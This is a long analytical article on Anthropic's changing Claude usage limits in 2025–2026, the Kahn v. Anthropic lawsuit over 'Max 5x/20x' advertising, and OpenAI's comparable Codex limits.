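The limits took effect on 28 August, but the largest wave of complaints came about a month later, after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. By then subscribers had a meter to measure with. Cubbins (2025) collected several reports:

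- One Max 20x subscriber had used up the week's Opus allowance in six hours of work. Anthropic's estimate was 24–40 hours.
- A developer had reached 70% of the weekly limit by Wednesday morning, after three or four hours of work over three days. At that pace, a full week's allowance would last between four and six hours.
- Others found that a five-hour session took up about 10% of the week, which left room for ten sessions.

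Some users who had worked through three sessions a day estimated that they had lost half to two-thirds of their capacity. Going from 21 sessions a week to ten is a loss of just over half. For someone who works only on weekdays, going from 15 sessions to ten is a loss of a third.

Pro subscribers had similar complaints. According to pforret, they reported getting six to eight hours a week instead of 40–80, and people filed more than 30 bug reports on GitHub, where Anthropic takes reports about Claude Code. One complaint was that two requests had used 27% of a five-hour allowance.

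These reports come from people who were unhappy enough to post, and some other subscribers told Cubbins's sources that their usage looked normal. Hours at a keyboard can also understate hours of work by Claude. Someone running four copies with Opus would use 24 hours of it in six, as Anthropic had warned. The stronger evidence comes from people who compared their usage with their own earlier weeks. The subscriber who ran out of Opus in six hours had previously worked heavily every day without coming close to the limit. Something had probably changed for at least some accounts, but subscribers could not tell what from the percentage on their usage meter.

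Anthropic replied in a long Reddit thread that it was "reviewing" the comments, and asked affected users to send their account details by direct message. This further irritated some of them, who argued that Anthropic had set the limits and so ought to know how many tokens made up each percentage point.

Anthropic did later find a counting error. On 24 November, its *Model usage attribution issues* (2025) reported that Claude had been recording some users' Sonnet usage as Opus usage. Anthropic fixed the problem within about an hour and a half of announcing it and reset the limits for everyone. Such an error could use up an allowance several times too fast, but Anthropic did not say when the error began, so it may have been unrelated to the complaints of September and October.

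From 25 to 31 December 2025, Anthropic doubled both the five-hour and the weekly limits for Pro and Max. Complaints returned in January 2026, when some developers claimed to have about 60% less capacity than before the promotion. According to pforret, Anthropic replied that the limits had simply gone back to normal.

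## How Anthropic changed the limits between March and September 2026

The complaints of January 2026 were essentially about whether the doubled holiday limits or the earlier ones counted as normal. The same dispute returned on a larger scale that summer, after a series of changes that began in March.

| Dates in 2026 | Limit affected | Change | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–28 March | Five-hour, outside weekday peak hours | Doubled | Free, Pro, Max, Team |
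| 26 March to 6 May | Five-hour, at weekday peak hours | Reduced by an unpublished amount | Free, Pro, Max |
| From 6 May | Five-hour, Claude Code only | Doubled | Pro, Max, Team, some Enterprise |
| 13 May to 13 September | Weekly, Claude Code only | 50% above the standard level | Pro, Max, Team, some Enterprise |
| From 14 September | Weekly, Claude Code only | 25% above the old standard level | Pro, Max, Team, some Enterprise |

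The Enterprise customers included here are those who pay per user instead of by consumption.

### The off-peak doubling in March

For two weeks in March, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limit outside peak hours, which it defined as 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Peak hours made up 30 of the 168 hours in a week, so the doubled limit applied more than four-fifths of the time. It covered conversations in the Claude app as well as Claude Code. Engadget's *Anthropic is doubling Claude's usage limits during off-peak hours* (2026) gave 27 March as the last day, but the terms in Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) give 28 March.

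The extra usage did not count toward the weekly limit. In a hypothetical example, a programmer's five-hour allowance lasts for two hours of steady work and the weekly allowance lasts for 20. During the promotion, the programmer could work for four hours in an off-peak window, and only two would count toward the 20. A programmer who worked only off-peak and used every window in full could have worked 40 hours in a week.

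Anthropic could do this because it needs enough computers for its busiest hours, and some of them are used less at night and on weekends. But according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic schedules the training of new models around peak hours, so subscribers who work at night may be competing with training for those computers.

### The tighter limit at peak hours

On 26 March, while the promotion was still running, Anthropic made the five-hour limit stricter at peak hours. Thariq Shihipar, a Claude Code engineer, announced on X that Free, Pro and Max users would reach their session limits faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, and that weekly limits would stay the same (quoted in TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours*, 2026).

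He expected about 7% of users to reach session limits they would not have reached before. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Pro subscribers were the most affected and that only about 2% of Max 20x subscribers would notice a difference.

Anthropic did not say how much faster. If peak-hour work counted one and a half times toward the session, the programmer's two hours would have shrunk to 80 minutes. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes users posting screenshots in late March that showed they had reached their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. But a five-hour allowance never guaranteed five hours of work, so the screenshots don't show how large the reduction was.

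The effect also depended on where people lived. In a 9-to-5 working day, five hours fell within peak time in New York, two in San Francisco and, after British clocks went forward on 29 March, four in London. Shihipar gave the British peak hours as 1 to 7 p.m. GMT, an hour later than Anthropic's help page for the promotion. The times 1 to 7 p.m. were correct for British Summer Time, which began three days after his post.

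Shihipar suggested moving large background jobs to off-peak hours. The Register's *Anthropic tweaks timed usage limits to discourage Claude demand during peak hours* reports that Anthropic had added capacity at those times, so the weekly total stayed the same and only its distribution changed. Someone who can leave an agent running in the evening could still get as much use as before, but a New Yorker who needs Claude in the morning and never came close to the weekly limit got less.

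Anthropic handled the announcement badly. Users had been complaining for days before Shihipar's post, and the help page for the promotion still said that peak-hour usage would remain unchanged until 28 March. TechRadar pointed out that Anthropic had announced the temporary doubling from Claude's official X account, but left an engineer to announce the reduction. Many subscribers probably never saw his post.

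### The May doubling and the SpaceX data center

On 6 May, after just under six weeks, Anthropic ended the peak-hour reduction in Claude Code for Pro and Max subscribers. It also doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for Pro, Max and Team subscribers and for Enterprise customers who pay per user. Anthropic gave no end date for either change, and it did not mention the peak-hour reduction for ordinary conversations in the app.

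In the same announcement, Anthropic said it would rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis. The agreement gave it more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on stage that day that the deal was meant to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026).

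Amodei also explained why Anthropic had run short. It had planned for tenfold annual growth, Fortune (2026) reported, but in the first quarter revenue and usage grew at a rate that would multiply them by 80 in a year. At that rate usage triples in three months, while tenfold annual growth would have increased it by about 80%. Usage at the end of March was therefore nearly 70% higher than Anthropic had planned for.

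Few suppliers can provide hundreds of megawatts in a month. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon was due to bring nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026, and its capacity from Google and Broadcom would only begin to arrive in 2027. SpaceX's Colossus 1 was already running. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, as saying he was willing to lease it because the company's AI business had moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2.

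### Why a doubled five-hour limit doesn't make the week longer

From 6 May, subscribers could use their weekly allowance faster, but Anthropic did not raise the weekly limits. It also counted the extra usage toward those limits, which it had not done in March.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the weekly limit for the programmer in the earlier example resets on Monday at 9:00, and they open windows at 9:00 and 14:00 every day. The table shows when their weekly allowance runs out if they use each window in full, ignoring the peak-hour reduction.

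| Period | Work per window | Work per week | Weekly allowance runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 6 May | 2 hours | 20 hours | Friday, 16:00 |
| 6–12 May | 4 hours | 20 hours | Wednesday, 13:00 |
| 13 May to 13 September | 4 hours | 30 hours | Thursday, 16:00 |
| From 14 September | 4 hours | 25 hours | Thursday, 10:00 |

The programmer got 20 hours in total both before and after the doubling. Before it, they had to stop at 11:00 and again at 16:00, but could work every day. Afterwards, they could work through both windows with only an hour's break for lunch, but had no usage left by Wednesday afternoon.

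Like the later change to Ultra, this change helped the people who had been reaching the five-hour limit without using up their weekly allowance. If the same programmer worked only on Mondays and Tuesdays, they could use 16 hours instead of eight.

Anthropic made a similar change to Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. It doubled Cowork's five-hour limit from 5 June to 5 August and left the weekly limit unchanged, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork June-August 2026 usage promotion* (2026).

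### The weekly increase and its five end dates

On 13 May, a week after the doubling, Anthropic raised the weekly limits in Claude Code by 50%. The limits for Cowork and for conversations with Claude stayed the same.

Anthropic did not explain how this worked, given that Claude Code and the app share one allowance. It could have counted each token used in Claude Code at two-thirds of the normal rate, which would make the allowance last 50% longer for coding but not for anything else.

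Unlike the May doubling, the increase was temporary. Its first end date was 13 July, according to Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*. Anthropic then changed the date four times:

- Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) extended it to 19 July.
- A version of the help page dated 18 July, one day before that deadline, extended it to 19 August.
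- On 18 August, again with one day to go, Anthropic announced an extension to 31 August.
- On 29 August, it said the increase would stay until a new permanent level took effect on 14 September.

Published counts of the promotion's extensions differ. Vonk called the extension to 31 August the fourth, though the dates he lists make it the third. *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) leaves out 19 August and so counts four end dates instead of five. The promotion ran for 124 days, exactly twice as long as first planned.

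Short extensions suited Anthropic better than they suited its subscribers. Vonk argues that a company has to honour a permanent increase even on its busiest day, but can choose when a promotion ends. Subscribers had to guess whether the extra capacity would still be there the following week. Vonk fitted his essential weekly jobs into the standard limit and used the extra for work he could postpone, such as large rewrites of existing code.

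When Anthropic extended the limit increase in August, it said that it hoped to make the increase permanent but that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks.

### Up 25% and down 17%

Eleven days later, Anthropic announced that it would keep half of the increase. ClaudeDevs, its X account for developers, posted that standard weekly limits in Claude Code would rise permanently by 25% on 14 September. It added in a second post that "compared to today, this works out to a 17% reduction" (Reece, 2026).

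Both figures are correct. If the standard weekly limit in early May was 100, the promotion raised it to 150, and the new permanent limit is 125. That is 25% above the early May limit and 16.7% below the promotional limit. Anthropic rounded the second figure to 17%.

Prices stayed the same, so subscribers who used their whole allowance in Claude Code paid 20% more per unit of usage than in August and 20% less than in early May.

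News headlines were split between the two comparisons. Saini's (2026) *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* gave the increase, while Le Monde Informatique's *Claude Code : ses limites hebdomadaires actuelles réduites de 17 %* gave the cut.

Anthropic had a reasonable case for describing the change as a 25% increase. Its help page had stated throughout the summer that the limits would return to their standard level of 100 when the promotion ended, so a permanent 125 was more than it had promised. But a subscriber who joined in June had never had a limit of 100 and saw only a cut from 150. Even long-standing subscribers had spent four months arranging their work around 150. Vonk, for example, had got used to scheduling heavy jobs for the morning after his weekly reset. Anyone deciding in September whether their plan still covered their work needed to know that the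 limits were falling by 17%.

Many readers thought Anthropic had tried to hide the cut. Reece had to read the posts a few times before concluding that they were bad news. X users attached a Community Note to the post about the 25% rise, which is a way to correct or explain a post. On Hacker News, some commenters called the announcement a lie.

Some reports went too far in claiming that Anthropic had deleted its original announcement and admitted the cut only in a second version. paddo found the original still online, in the same thread as the second post and published in the same minute. But the first post, which had 5.4 million views by early September, could spread without the second. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by putting both numbers in the first post.

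Anthropic gave subscribers 16 days to prepare, unlike in March. They still didn't know how much work the new level would allow because, as paddo notes, Anthropic had published no weekly estimate in hours since 2025.

### How much capacity explains

AI companies have to buy computing capacity before they know how many customers they will have. If they buy too little, subscribers run into limits and may leave for a competitor, and if they buy too much, they pay for machines nobody uses. Axios reported that Amodei has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, and has signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while.

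A company that runs short could raise its prices instead of limiting use. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing, told Scientific American that companies currently prefer limits because they let everybody keep using the product.

A shortage at busy hours calls for a tighter five-hour limit, while a general shortage calls for a lower weekly limit. Anthropic's changes in the spring fit this pattern. It tightened the five-hour limit when mornings were overloaded and relaxed it on the day it announced the SpaceX capacity.

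The evidence is weaker for September. Anthropic had warned of tight capacity in August, and Notebookcheck's *Anthropic announces a 25% increase to Claude Code limits* reported that Anthropic cited platform stability as the reason for the lower level, but neither of the two posts gives a reason. paddo offers another explanation for the timing. Anthropic had put Fable 5 on paid usage in July and partly backed down within two weeks, so ending the promotion that month would have started a second dispute with the same customers. This is a guess about Anthropic's motives, but it is compatible with a capacity shortage.

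AI companies also need computing power for research, so new data centers don't necessarily lead to higher limits. Heim cited reports that research and development took up about 60% of their computing power. In May, however, Anthropic said that the SpaceX capacity would benefit Pro and Max subscribers.

Anthropic now has two agreements with SpaceX for computing capacity, which together cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to *Anthropic, Amended*, an analysis of Anthropic's stock market filing (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Either company can end an agreement by giving 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one and from March for the other. If SpaceX gave notice in January, Anthropic would have until early April to replace the capacity under that agreement or reduce its use.

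## The lawsuit over "5x or 20x more usage"

Karl Kahn, a subscriber in Washington, D.C., started on Pro in June 2025 and moved to Max 5x in January 2026. Around 21 April 2026, while Anthropic still had a lower five-hour limit at peak hours, he upgraded to the $200 Max 20x plan. Within weeks he was hitting its weekly limit, and on 14 June he sued Anthropic in the federal court for the Northern District of California.

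*Kahn v. Anthropic* (3:26-cv-05763) is about the phrase "5x or 20x more usage than Pro", which Anthropic's sales pages used to describe what Max buyers would get. Anthropic says this meant usage per five-hour session. Kahn says people who pay by the month would take it to mean usage per month. On 6 November a judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue.

### A proposed class action

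At list prices, Kahn had paid roughly $750 for Max by the time he sued, far less than suing a large company costs. A class action solves this by letting one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Kahn's is still a proposed class action because the court has not yet decided whether the subscribers' claims are similar enough to be heard together.

In his *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief*, Kahn defines the class as people in the US who bought Max 5x or Max 20x on Claude's website or in its desktop app since 9 April 2025, the day Max went on sale. This definition excludes companies and apparently anyone who subscribed through a phone's app store. Kahn believes the class has thousands of members, about 18% of them in California. He argues that members elsewhere can also rely on California law, because Anthropic's terms apply it to disputes with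 subscribers.

Kahn asked for damages or refunds, legal fees and a court order to stop the advertising. Anthropic declined to comment at the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max plans*.

By the start of September, Anthropic had asked the court to dismiss the case. A second subscriber, Solomon Smith, then joined Kahn in a consolidated complaint, probably the 8 September filing that Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* described as a new class action. Kahn had made five legal claims in June, and the consolidated complaint added a sixth, that Anthropic had not dealt with subscribers in good faith. On 22 September, Anthropic again asked the court to dismiss the case.

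### What buyers saw

Kahn's complaint describes each purchase screen. A new customer created an account, ticked a box to accept Anthropic's terms and reached a page titled "Plans that grow with you", where Anthropic offered Max buyers 5x or 20x more usage than Pro. Clicking on Max opened a second screen with the price and multiplier of each version, and a "Save 50%" label on Max 20x. The customer then entered a card number and agreed to a recurring monthly charge.

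According to Kahn, none of these screens stated what period the multipliers applied to. The small print at the bottom of the plans page said that usage limits applied and that Anthropic could change its prices and plans. The words "usage limits" linked to a help page of general tips, which linked to a page about the Max plan. The second page mentioned sessions and said that weekly limits reset after seven days. Customers could subscribe without opening either page.

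A buyer who followed both links would have learned that Max had a weekly limit, but not how it compared with Pro's, which was the most useful number. Without it, they couldn't tell whether $200 bought 20 times Pro's weekly usage or ten times.

Kahn also argues that even someone who read the Max help page would expect 20 times Pro's usage over a week or a month. This argument is less convincing because the page tied the multiplier to a session, though Kahn says Anthropic did not define "session" there.

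### Evidence that the weekly allowance fell short

Kahn's main evidence is the July 2025 emails, in which Anthropic's estimates of weekly hours came to 3.5 times Pro's for Max 5x and six times Pro's for Max 20x. The figures help his case because they are Anthropic's own. But the estimates were five months old when he bought Max 5x and nine months old when he bought Max 20x, and Anthropic had reportedly raised the limits on Max in between.

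In places Kahn gives the weekly multiple of Max 20x as "six to eight". The eight is based on Opus hours. Anthropic gave no Opus figure for Pro, so Kahn assumed that Pro had one-fifth of the hours on Max 5x. That assumption is odd because his lawsuit claims that Max 5x did not deliver five times Pro. If he had used his own ratio of 3.5 between Max 5x and Pro, Max 20x would have had only four to 5.6 times Pro's Opus hours.

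He also reports that one five-hour session on Max 20x, the most expensive plan, could take up 15% of his weekly allowance if he used it fully. At that rate, a week holds about 6.7 full sessions. To work out the weekly multiple, we also need to know how much of a Pro subscriber's weekly allowance a full Pro session used. The table shows what the 15% would mean in three cases.

| If a full Pro session used this share of Pro's week | The weekly multiple of Max 20x was |
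|---|---|
| 15% | 20 |
| 7.5% | 10 |
| 4.5% | 6 |

Kahn does not date the session either, which matters because Anthropic doubled the five-hour limit in Claude Code on 6 May and raised the weekly limit by 50% a week later. A full off-peak session that used 15% of the weekly limit in late April would have used 30% after the first change and 20% after the second.

Some of the customer complaints Kahn quotes are more informative. One subscriber moved from Max 5x to Max 20x and compared the two using ccusage, a tool that reads Claude Code's usage records. The weekly allowance on Max 20x was 1.4 to 2.5 times as large, while the plan names implied four times. Today's official ratio of two falls within that range. This is only one person's measurement, but unlike the 15% figure, it compares the same person on both plans.

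Kahn says he budgeted and monitored his usage on Max 5x for more than three months before upgrading, so he presumably knew that Claude had weekly limits. Anthropic could argue that he was not misled about them. He could answer that he knew about the limits but not that paying twice as much would only double them, especially when the upgrade screen advertised a saving.

### Testing the "Save 50%" label

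Max 20x cost twice as much as Max 5x, so a 50% saving per unit of usage required four times the usage. Whether subscribers got that depends on how usage is measured. The table compares the plans by the price of one Pro-sized allowance and by the price of an hour, which Kahn calculated by dividing the monthly price by 4.3 times the emailed weekly hours.

| What the subscriber pays for | Max 5x | Max 20x | Max 20x compared with Max 5x |
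|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price per Pro-sized five-hour allowance | $20 | $10 | 50% cheaper |
| Monthly price per Pro-sized weekly allowance, at the multiples Anthropic gives now | $20 | $20 | The same |
| An hour of Sonnet 4, by the 2025 emails | 8.3–16.6 cents | 9.7–19.4 cents | 17% dearer |
| An hour of Opus 4, by the 2025 emails | $0.66–$1.55 | $1.16–$1.94 | 25–75% dearer |

The "5x or 20x more usage" label was accurate for a five-hour window. Before August 2025, when there was no weekly limit, it would also have been accurate for a whole month. After the weekly limit began, subscribers who used their full weekly allowance saved nothing, and based on the 2025 hours, they paid extra.

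The weakness of the hours as evidence, here as in the rest of Kahn's case, is that Anthropic may have meant subscribers to add the Sonnet and Opus hours together. But adding them doesn't make the label accurate. If one hour of Opus counts as five of Sonnet, Max 20x still cost 19–34% more per hour than Max 5x.

I̶n̶ some ways the label is harder for Anthropic to defend than the multiplier.

A multiplier could refer to a session, but Anthropic billed Max monthly and put the label next to a monthly price. A buyer would naturally take the label to mean half the price for a month's usage.

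### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic's main argument is that the multipliers meant usage per session. It told the court that the plan terms were clear on this and that reading them otherwise took "impermissible leaps", according to Mealey's *Anthropic: Claude Usage Advertising Isn't Deceptive* (2026). Max went on sale before there was a weekly limit, which gives the argument some support.

The word "usage" causes difficulty because "20x more usage" sounds like an amount. A five-hour limit works more like a speed, because it controls how much a subscriber can do in a short time. When an internet provider advertises a connection 20 times faster, customers don't read that as a claim about their monthly total, as they would if a phone company offered 20 times more data on a monthly plan.

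Anthropic also argued that it had disclosed the limits. 凤凰网's *Anthropic因Claude Max“5倍20倍用量”宣传被诉 美国法院裁定需应诉* (2026) reports that the company pointed to its website's explanation of weekly limits and its rules for adjusting them. On one of the main sales pages, an asterisk followed the words "more usage". These disclosures are a good answer to anyone who says they expected no weekly limit, but a weaker one to Kahn and Smith, who complain about the size of the limit.

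Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reports another of the company's arguments. Anthropic told the judge that the plaintiffs were ignoring what it had actually promised, and called the case a "failed effort to accuse Anthropic of deception". Anthropic never promised Max subscribers a fixed number of tokens or hours, but a multiplier is still a promise about how much usage they get relative to Pro, whatever the size of Pro's allowance. The argument works better against the complaint that Anthropic tightened limits partway through a billing period.

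Finally, Anthropic argued that a Claude subscription is neither a "good" nor a "service" under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, a California law against deceptive sales practices, and that Kahn and Smith are not "consumers" under it.

### How the judge read the advertising

A motion to dismiss asks a judge to end a case before the two sides exchange evidence. The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would be enough for a legal claim. Alex Tse, the magistrate judge in charge of the case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, granted Anthropic's motion in part and denied it in part. He wrote in the *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss* that the advertising was "plausibly misleading, so the case will move forward".

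The test under the consumer law is whether a significant portion of consumers, acting reasonably, could be misled. Whether an advertisement deceives people is usually a question of fact, so judges rarely dismiss a case on this point, and only if the advertisement itself makes deception impossible to prove.

Tse reasoned that because subscribers pay monthly, they could reasonably expect "20x more usage than Pro" to mean 20 times more per month. He cited the plaintiffs' figures of 3.5 and six times Pro's weekly usage, which he took as true for the purpose of the motion.

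He added that a Max subscriber may reach the weekly limit sooner than a Pro subscriber, and a Max 20x subscriber sooner than one on Max 5x. This is right if each of them uses every session in full, but a subscriber who upgrades and keeps working at the same pace should run out later. Tse quoted a complaint that describes the opposite, from a subscriber who had used half the week's allowance on Max 20x by the third day. The week before, the same subscriber had worked just as heavily on Max 5x, and the allowance had lasted until Saturday. Neither the session limit nor a weekly allowance twice as large can explain that, so either the work was heavier than it seemed or something else had changed.

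### Disclosures away from the sales page

The help pages did not persuade Tse. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his finding that the explanation about sessions was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages". This matches the route in Kahn's complaint, which goes from the small print to the page of tips and then to the page about Max.

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026), the asterisked notice on the sales page said only that usage limits applied and did not mention that the multipliers were per session.

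One of the decisions that Tse relied on, *Whiteside v. Kimberly Clark*, concerned baby wipes sold as "plant-based". The appeals court rejected the claims about packages with an asterisk and a line on the front giving the share of plant-based material, but allowed the claims about packages without them. That line corrected the impression that the wipes were entirely plant-based, whereas "Usage limits apply" does not correct the impression that the limits are 20 times higher.

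Anthropic could have avoided the problem by adding "per five-hour session" next to the multiplier. It had used similar words on one of its sales pages in July 2025.

凤凰网 reports that Tse thought explanations away from the sales page were not enough to dismiss the case at this stage. He did not decide that companies must put every limit on that page. Anthropic can still try to show that most buyers understood the offer or read the help pages.

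### Which claims survived

Three of the six claims can continue, one of them for Smith alone.

| Claim | What the plaintiffs say Anthropic did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers Legal Remedies Act | Misrepresented how much usage Max provides | Continues for Smith, dismissed for Kahn |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Advertised the multipliers without good reason to believe them | Continues |
| Breach of contract | Delivered less usage than it had promised | Continues |
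| False Advertising Law | Published misleading claims about usage and savings | Dismissed |
| Unfair Competition Law | Used unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Dismissed |
| Good faith and fair dealing | Tightened limits during billing periods | Dismissed |

Kahn's consumer-law claim failed because that law protects people who buy something for personal use, and Tse found that he had not given enough detail to show that his use wasn't commercial. In June, Kahn had said his use was personal, but he had also written about programming tasks, managing his projects and having to halt his work. Programmers often use the same subscription for a job and a hobby, so other Max subscribers may have the same problem.

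Smith gave enough detail, but Tse's order mentions only his upgrade to Max 5x. So unless Kahn fixes his own claim, the consumer-law part of the case may depend on a buyer of the cheaper plan, where the gap between advertised and actual usage was smaller. Tse rejected Anthropic's argument that the law does not cover Claude subscriptions.

The contract and misrepresentation claims don't depend on personal use, so they matter for people who bought Max for work. The July 2025 emails are most important to the misrepresentation claim. Kahn argues that Anthropic had no reasonable grounds for advertising 5x and 20x when its own estimates were lower.

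Constantin does not give Tse's reasons for dismissing the claims under the False Advertising Law and the Unfair Competition Law. In private lawsuits, both laws offer refunds and court orders but not damages, and federal courts often dismiss such claims when damages would be an adequate remedy, which may have happened here. Constantin does report that Tse rejected the idea that Anthropic acted unfairly by tightening limits during billing periods, which presumably refers to the good-faith claim. Of the rulings in Anthropic's favor, this one matters most to subscribers because mid-month changes to the limits were common in 2026.

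Tse dismissed these claims with leave to amend, meaning that the plaintiffs may rewrite them and try again. Kahn, for example, could describe what he builds with Claude Code and whether anyone pays him for it. Anthropic had wanted the case dismissed "with prejudice", which would have stopped the plaintiffs from bringing the same claims again.

### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

"Plausibly misleading" is a judgment about the complaint. Tse has not found that Anthropic deceived anyone, broke a contract or owes anyone money. He had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so he did not decide whether the weekly multiple of Max 20x was six, ten or some other number.

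That number may become easier to establish. In the next stage of a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and Anthropic presumably has records of every limit it has set. With those records, the plaintiffs would no longer need to infer the number from estimated hours. The public might not see the figures, though, since companies often ask courts to keep such records confidential.

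The plaintiffs also need evidence that a significant portion of ordinary buyers misunderstood the advertising. A few angry posts are not enough, so lawyers in such cases often commission surveys. To represent other buyers, Kahn and Smith have to persuade the court to approve the class. Anthropic could object that the class members bought different plans, for different purposes, at times when different limits applied.

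The timing is a serious complication. This table compares the advertised multiples with the available figures for weekly usage.

| Period or estimate | Max 5x | Max 20x |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April to 27 August 2025 | No weekly limit | No weekly limit |
| July 2025 emails, Sonnet hours only | 3.5x, 30% short | 6x, 70% short |
| July 2025 emails, Sonnet and Opus hours together | 5.4–5.7x, no shortfall | 8.5–9x, 55–58% short |
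| Anthropic's figures since 30 October 2026 | 5x, no shortfall | 10x, 50% short |

People who used Max only before the weekly limits began would find it hard to show any loss. Those who bought Max 5x later have a case under only one of the three estimates. Max 20x fell short by at least half under all three, so its buyers have a much stronger claim, if the court accepts that "20x" referred to more than the usage in a single session.

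The two sides could also disagree about what a shortfall is worth. If subscribers paid $200 for 20 times Pro's usage and got only 10 times, they could ask for half their money back, or $100 a month. Kahn's complaint counts everything subscribers paid as damages. Anthropic could reply that ten Pro plans would also have cost $200, so nobody paid more than the usage was worth.

### What the renaming changes

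Unlike the offer in the lawsuit, Ultra now has no number in its name, and Anthropic's plan table lists its weekly limit as ten times Pro's. A new subscriber would struggle to argue that they expected 20 times as much.

The new names also leave less for a court order to fix. Kahn asked for an order to stop the advertising, and Anthropic has now dropped the Max 20x name on its own. An order could still matter to the plaintiffs because nothing else would prevent Anthropic from going back to the old wording.

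The renaming does not settle past buyers' claims. Anthropic did not raise the weekly limit to 20 times Pro's, and a clearer name in November does not compensate someone who relied on the old one in April. Lifting the five-hour limit does not resolve the plaintiffs' complaint either, because it is about the weekly total.

The explanation that came with the new names could help either side. Mike Overell's apology supports Anthropic's position in court that "20x" described the five-hour limit. But he also confirmed that the weekly limit was only ten times Pro's, which gives the plaintiffs an official figure for the shortfall, though a smaller one than they had calculated.

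Under federal rules of evidence, plaintiffs generally cannot use a later improvement to prove that a company was at fault, so the renaming may help them little. But an employee's statements about their own area of work are usually admissible against the employer. Anthropic might argue that Overell's remarks were part of the improvement and deserve the same protection.

### Since the order

Kahn and Smith had until 2 December to file an amended complaint, according to Radar Digital. If they did, Anthropic can ask the court to dismiss the new version too. If they did not, Anthropic has until 16 December to answer the existing one. As of 5 December, the press had not reported a new complaint, or either side using Overell's apology in court.

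An answer to a complaint reveals more than a motion to dismiss. So far Anthropic has been able to argue that the plaintiffs would have no case even if their facts were right. In an answer, it has to admit each allegation, deny it or say that it doesn't know. It can't plausibly claim not to know its own weekly limits, so it would have to admit or deny any allegations about them.

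## Similar limits at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI dropped the five-hour limit from its $200 plan in July 2026, more than three months before Anthropic did the same for verified Ultra accounts. Google advertised its top plan as having no weekly limit, but subscribers then hit one.

### OpenAI's six weeks without a five-hour limit

OpenAI sells ChatGPT Plus for $20 a month and three larger plans, Pro 100, Pro 200 and Pro 500, which are named after their monthly prices. All of them include Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks such as making presentations. Codex and Work share one allowance.

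In spring 2026, OpenAI's Codex had a five-hour limit. VentureBeat reported in April that Plus subscribers could send 20–100 messages to GPT-5.4 every five hours when working on their own computers, and that OpenAI might also apply weekly limits.

On 12 July, OpenAI temporarily lifted the five-hour limit for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers, according to a reply in *Has the 5-hour usage session been removed from Codex CLI?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The weekly limit stayed. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6, and Thibault "Tibo" Sottiaux, the head of Codex and ChatGPT, wrote that the change let people explore what the model could do. Codex Resets' *Usage Limit Reset Tracker*, which collects his posts, shows that he also gave out free resets as Codex and Work passed 7, 8 and 9 million active users.

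Some heavy users ran into the weekly limit instead. In *Codex Weekly Quota Exhausted on 20x Plan*, D_Anil_Reddy complained of reaching it during normal professional work. Another subscriber replied that they had upgraded from Plus to Pro and then used up the week's quota in two days.

On 24 August, Tibo announced that the five-hour limit would return for Plus subscribers the next day, as 9to5Mac's *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users* reported. He wrote that he had mentioned the plan earlier and then postponed it, according to tbreak. The Pro plans kept only their weekly limit. The five-hour limit apparently also applies to some Business customers, because the 24 October version of OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex* lists it for Business Standard as well as Plus.

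Android Authority (2026) summarised OpenAI's reasons as managing resources and continuing to offer generous weekly usage. These aims are connected because a five-hour limit spreads the work out, so the same computers can support a larger weekly allowance.

That doesn't explain why Pro subscribers were spared. There are probably far fewer of them than Plus subscribers, and many pay extra to avoid interruptions.

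### How Plus subscribers responded

The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026) collected comments from that week on Hacker News and GitHub. One subscriber joked that the most transformative technology ever created was being delivered in five-hour increments. Another said the limit had stopped a project halfway through and forced them to upgrade.

Others were more bothered by the free resets. One commenter called this "a slightly entitled complaint", but said an unexpected reset could waste 80% of their remaining usage. Someone who has saved 80% of the weekly allowance for a big job on Friday gets only 20% back from a reset on Tuesday. The reset can also start a new seven-day period, so the refresh they expected on Friday moves to the following Tuesday.

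OpenAI partly solves this with "banked" resets, which subscribers can save and use when they choose, until an expiry date. Subscribers can use a reset only if less than 80% remains on at least one of the limits it covers.

The AI Downside exists to document AI's downsides, so its selection probably leans towards complaints. But it also quotes a user who called the value of the $20 plan "insane", and it notes that free resets are a giveaway.

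### The planned cut and the doubling of 29 October

On 29 September, OpenAI launched Pro 500 and announced that it would halve the Work and Codex usage on Pro 200 while keeping the price at $200. Constantin (2026), in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*, also reported that OpenAI had committed not to bring back the five-hour limit on Pro 200. OpenAI was therefore planning much the same combination that Anthropic adopted a month later, with no five-hour limit but less weekly usage than many subscribers expected.

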